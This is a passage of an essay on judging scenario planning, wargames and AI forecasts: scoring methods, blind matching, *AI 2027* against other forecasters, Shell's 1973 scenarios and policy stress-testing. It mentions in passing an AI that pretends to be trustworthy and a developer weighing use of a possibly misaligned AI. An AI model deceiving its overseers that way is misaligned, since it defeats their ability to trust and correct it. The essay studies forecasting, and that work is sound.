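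Playing more games doesn't solve this, because it only measures more precisely how often players make a given choice. Schwabe (1994) draws a related distinction in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, writing that gaming is "not a solution method" and that a good game produces understanding.

Organisers could test whether the share of plays in which an event happens works as a probability by checking its calibration. For example, they could collect all the events that happened in about 80% of plays, across many different games, and see whether about 80% of those events later happened in the world. The published AI exercises have far too few events with known outcomes for this. *Gaming* (Brewer, 1974) already listed validation among the questions that people who wanted to forecast with games had yet to answer.

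### Covering everything and saying nothing

Scenario planners usually write several scenarios, which makes it easier for one of them to come true. Scoblic's example has four for China in 2050: it dominates the world, is the leading power in Asia and some other regions, stagnates, or suffers a crisis that threatens its existence. Few plausible futures would fall far outside all of these, so it won't be impressive if one turns out roughly right. A planner would learn much more from four narrow scenarios, but they would probably all be wrong.

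A grader can measure this trade-off by asking informed people how likely at least one scenario in the set is to come true. If one does, a set given a 95% chance scores only 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, a set given a 50% chance scores 0.69, and a set given a 10% chance scores 2.3.

Scenario writers can also show how likely they think each scenario is by dividing 100% among the scenarios and "none of these". On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, a writer who gives 20% to each of four scenarios and 20% to "none of these" will score 1.61 whatever happens. A writer who gives 60% to the scenario that comes true will score 0.51, and one who gives it 5% will score 3.00. This method works only if no future can fit two scenarios. Scoblic notes that planners' scenarios usually aren't mutually exclusive, so the writers would have to draw clearer boundaries first.

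### Picking the scenario out of a line-up

Splitting a scenario into claims can lose how its events fit together, which may be the best thing about it. Blind matching tests the whole scenario instead. Judges read a neutral account of what happened and, say, five scenarios with names and dates removed, one from the game and four decoys. They choose the scenario that best fits the account, without knowing which one came from the game.

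A judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time. If organisers run the test on ten unrelated games, each with its own real history, a judge who guesses will choose correctly in six or more of them less than 1% of the time. Twenty judges who all choose correctly for one game are much weaker evidence, because they may all be reacting to the same chance resemblance.

The choice of decoys determines what the test measures. Decoys written by other informed people at the time of the game serve as a baseline the game has to beat. If all five scenarios share the same briefing and differ only in the players' decisions, a match can't be due to the designers' good guesses. For SIGMA II-64, every version could begin with Marines at Danang. Hanoi might call off the war after a month of bombing in one decoy, and Johnson might withdraw in another. Judges might choose the real game because the North keeps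 sending troops south in it, or reject it because the Americans bomb China.

Event 201 would do well against decoy scenarios about influenza and much worse against decoys about other new coronaviruses. An organiser could make almost any game look prophetic by adding absurd decoys, so somebody else should write them, preferably before the real events happen.

### *AI 2027* against other forecasters

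In October 2026, Todd published one of the broadest comparisons of AI forecasts, covering about 18 months. By his account, superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

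| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | They reached $100 billion by July |
| The largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | Anthropic was at about $65 billion |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | It reached this level in April |
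| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was well above the average | It scored 53% by the end of 2025 |

*AI 2027* did well here, but it is hard to say how well. The groups answered different questions at different times, and later forecasters know more. Company leaders also make many statements about the future, and nobody fixed a list of them in advance. Todd's verdict on *AI 2027* also relies partly on its team's own grades.

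A bigger problem is that most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which Todd says was unclear in early 2025. It did last, so people who had predicted fast progress were right about almost everything. If it hadn't, they would have been wrong about almost everything, and the superforecasters would have looked wise. Eighteen months of results on many benchmarks can therefore be closer to one test than to dozens.

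The survey that Epoch AI analysed also suggests that "almost everyone underestimated it" is a little too strong. Its median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents were too optimistic. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. *AI 2027* looks far-sighted compared with superforecasters, but more ordinary compared with people who already shared much of its outlook. Within the survey, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast 2025 no better than those who expected them later.

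Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026. They deserve less credit for this than it seems, because no change was the default assumption.

### Shell before 1973

Many scenario planners would object to this scoring because they think a scenario succeeds if it changes how people think, even if its events never happen. The classic statement of this view is by Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They are based on the assumption that tomorrow will be like today, so managers learn to trust them, and the forecasts fail when something important changes.

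Until the early 1970s, Shell planned six years ahead on the assumption that its business would keep growing as it had before. Wack's team looked instead for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose effects have not yet appeared. His example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about it can predict that Rishikesh will flood within two days and that places further downstream will flood a few days later.

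The team studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but couldn't usefully spend much more money, so it had little reason to keep raising production. Indonesia could have used the money but lacked the reserves. Iran's reserves would run down, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. "If we were Iranian," Wack writes, "we would behave the same way." Green and Armstrong found this kind of role thinking to be little better than chance, but Shell's planners had much more information and time than the students in their study.

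In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top managers. In one, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate prices. In the other, there was enough oil. The team included the second family mainly to show how implausible it was. One of its scenarios needed what the team called three miracles: large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers who gladly used up their reserves for money that inflation would erode, and no wars or accidents while there was no spare capacity.

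The disruption came in October 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo. Shell's scenarios were right about the direction and the reasons, but placed it about two years too late. They deserve credit, though Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a BP study from around 1971 that also forecast that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, would deliberately limit supply.

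The scenarios did less well by Wack's own preferred test. In the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Wack believes that a revised set in 1973 worked much better, but says that the events of October soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. The embargo would have changed many minds without any scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say more bluntly that Shell's first scenarios were prescient but that the company ignored them because the planners had involved too few of its leaders.

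Shell's later successes and failures don't settle whether its scenarios helped. The introduction to Wack's article says Shell sold surplus oil in 1981, before a glut, while its competitors were stockpiling. But strategy+business points to extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid. Schoemaker and Phadnis add that Shell, like many others, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall. We can't know how Shell would have done without scenarios, so the record supports only the fairly modest claim that good analysts foresaw a crisis and had trouble getting their colleagues to act.

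Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about prediction, but Wack writes that his team first tried to produce scenarios they wouldn't be ashamed of when they later compared them with reality. They changed their aim after managers failed to respond. That was sensible, but accuracy still mattered, because persuading Shell's managers to believe in the three miracles would also have changed their thinking, and would probably have cost the company a lot of money.

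### Changed minds in the field

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues tested whether scenarios change experts' judgement. They held three workshops at American transport agencies, where company heads, officials and other experts assessed investments in roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. The researchers randomly divided the experts among three or four scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. Each group discussed its own scenario in the morning, and everyone compared all the scenarios after lunch.

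At a port, experts changed 70% of their recommendations, or their confidence in them, after seeing all the scenarios. Their average confidence stayed almost exactly the same, at 81%. Two earlier experiments on students had found opposite effects on confidence.

The third workshop gave the most practical result. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, which was to commit to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. There was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The researchers also identified the more flexible options in the questionnaire, which may have hinted at the answer they hoped for.

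Whether a scenario changes minds should be used cautiously as a test of its value, because a single scenario can shift people's views to suit the future it describes. When experts at the port changed their view of an investment that was useful in their assigned scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69% were against it. This result is partly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. But the experts were assigned scenarios at random, so if the scenarios moved people in different directions, they can't all have moved them closer to the truth. Someone who plays a single vivid AI game is in much the same position, because they also see only one possible future.

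Behaviour over several years is better evidence than a questionnaire. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical company, Alchemy, that tested its plans for Asia against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, it had made smooth progress on projects that suited most of the scenarios and was suspending those that suited only one. The company seems to have used what it learned, but there is no similar company that did not use scenarios to compare it with.

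### Questions that tell futures apart

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2020) proposes using scenarios and probability forecasts together. Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios often give too broad a view of the future to be useful, while forecasts give too narrow a view. They suggest that planners write several scenarios and identify near-term events that would indicate which one is coming. Forecasters would then estimate the probability of each event, and planners would prepare accordingly.

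Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) uses Covid-19 as an example. In one scenario the virus is soon under control, and in another it lasts for years and disrupts globalisation. Forecasters could estimate the chance that an effective vaccine would be available by the following spring. If they thought that unlikely, a government would have reason to prepare for the longer scenario.

A good question has answers whose probabilities differ widely between scenarios. Suppose an event has a 60% chance in one scenario and 20% in another, and a planner thinks the two scenarios equally likely. If the event happens, she should now consider the first scenario 75% likely. If the event had a 60% chance in both, it would not change her estimate. Scoblic's questions for the China scenarios vary in this respect. One asks whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023. A "yes" would be striking,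 but a "no" would be weak evidence, because even a very successful China might not grow that fast. He recommends using a varied cluster of questions so that no single one gets too much weight.

RAND and Metaculus have turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, planners break each scenario down into the forces that drive it and the signals that would reveal them. They turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions, feed the answers back into the scenarios, and revise a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions. The procedure takes years of upkeep, and the institution running it may close in that time, as the RAND programme behind the method has.

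The approach also works better for the near future than for the events that most worry AI researchers. Questions in the intelligence agency's tournament generally concerned events less than a year away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to risks of human extinction, because feedback is slow and early events that could stand in for the final outcome are hard to find. Forecasters have much more to go on when asked whether a company is likely to report a superhuman coder next year than when asked which early sign would distinguish a trustworthy AI from one that is pretending to be.

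### Testing a policy with a story

A scenario can also test a plan, even if its events never happen. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal for managing advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests. Some proposals turn out to have no content. For example, someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may discover as soon as they start writing that they don't know who would build it.

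The group found a gap in its own plans this way. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, it realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities as well.

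Another of its examples is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be misaligned while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The group argues that the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. A supporter could fairly reply, as the group accepts, that the law is meant for other dangers, such as criminal misuse. The two sides then disagree about which future is more likely, which is at least a clearer argument than one about whether liability is good.

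Passing the test proves little, because a skilled writer can make a bad policy succeed on paper. The project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction company, which shouldn't bid without one but needs more than that to win the contract. It also warns that writers may come to believe too strongly in the future they describe, and recommends policies that would work in several futures. One reader objected that real leaders don't always follow their interests, so a story in which everybody does may also be unrealistic.

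A tabletop exercise deals with part of this problem because the policy's supporter no longer controls the other characters. If she proposes a treaty, someone else plays the government that might cheat on it and has half an hour to work out how to cheat.
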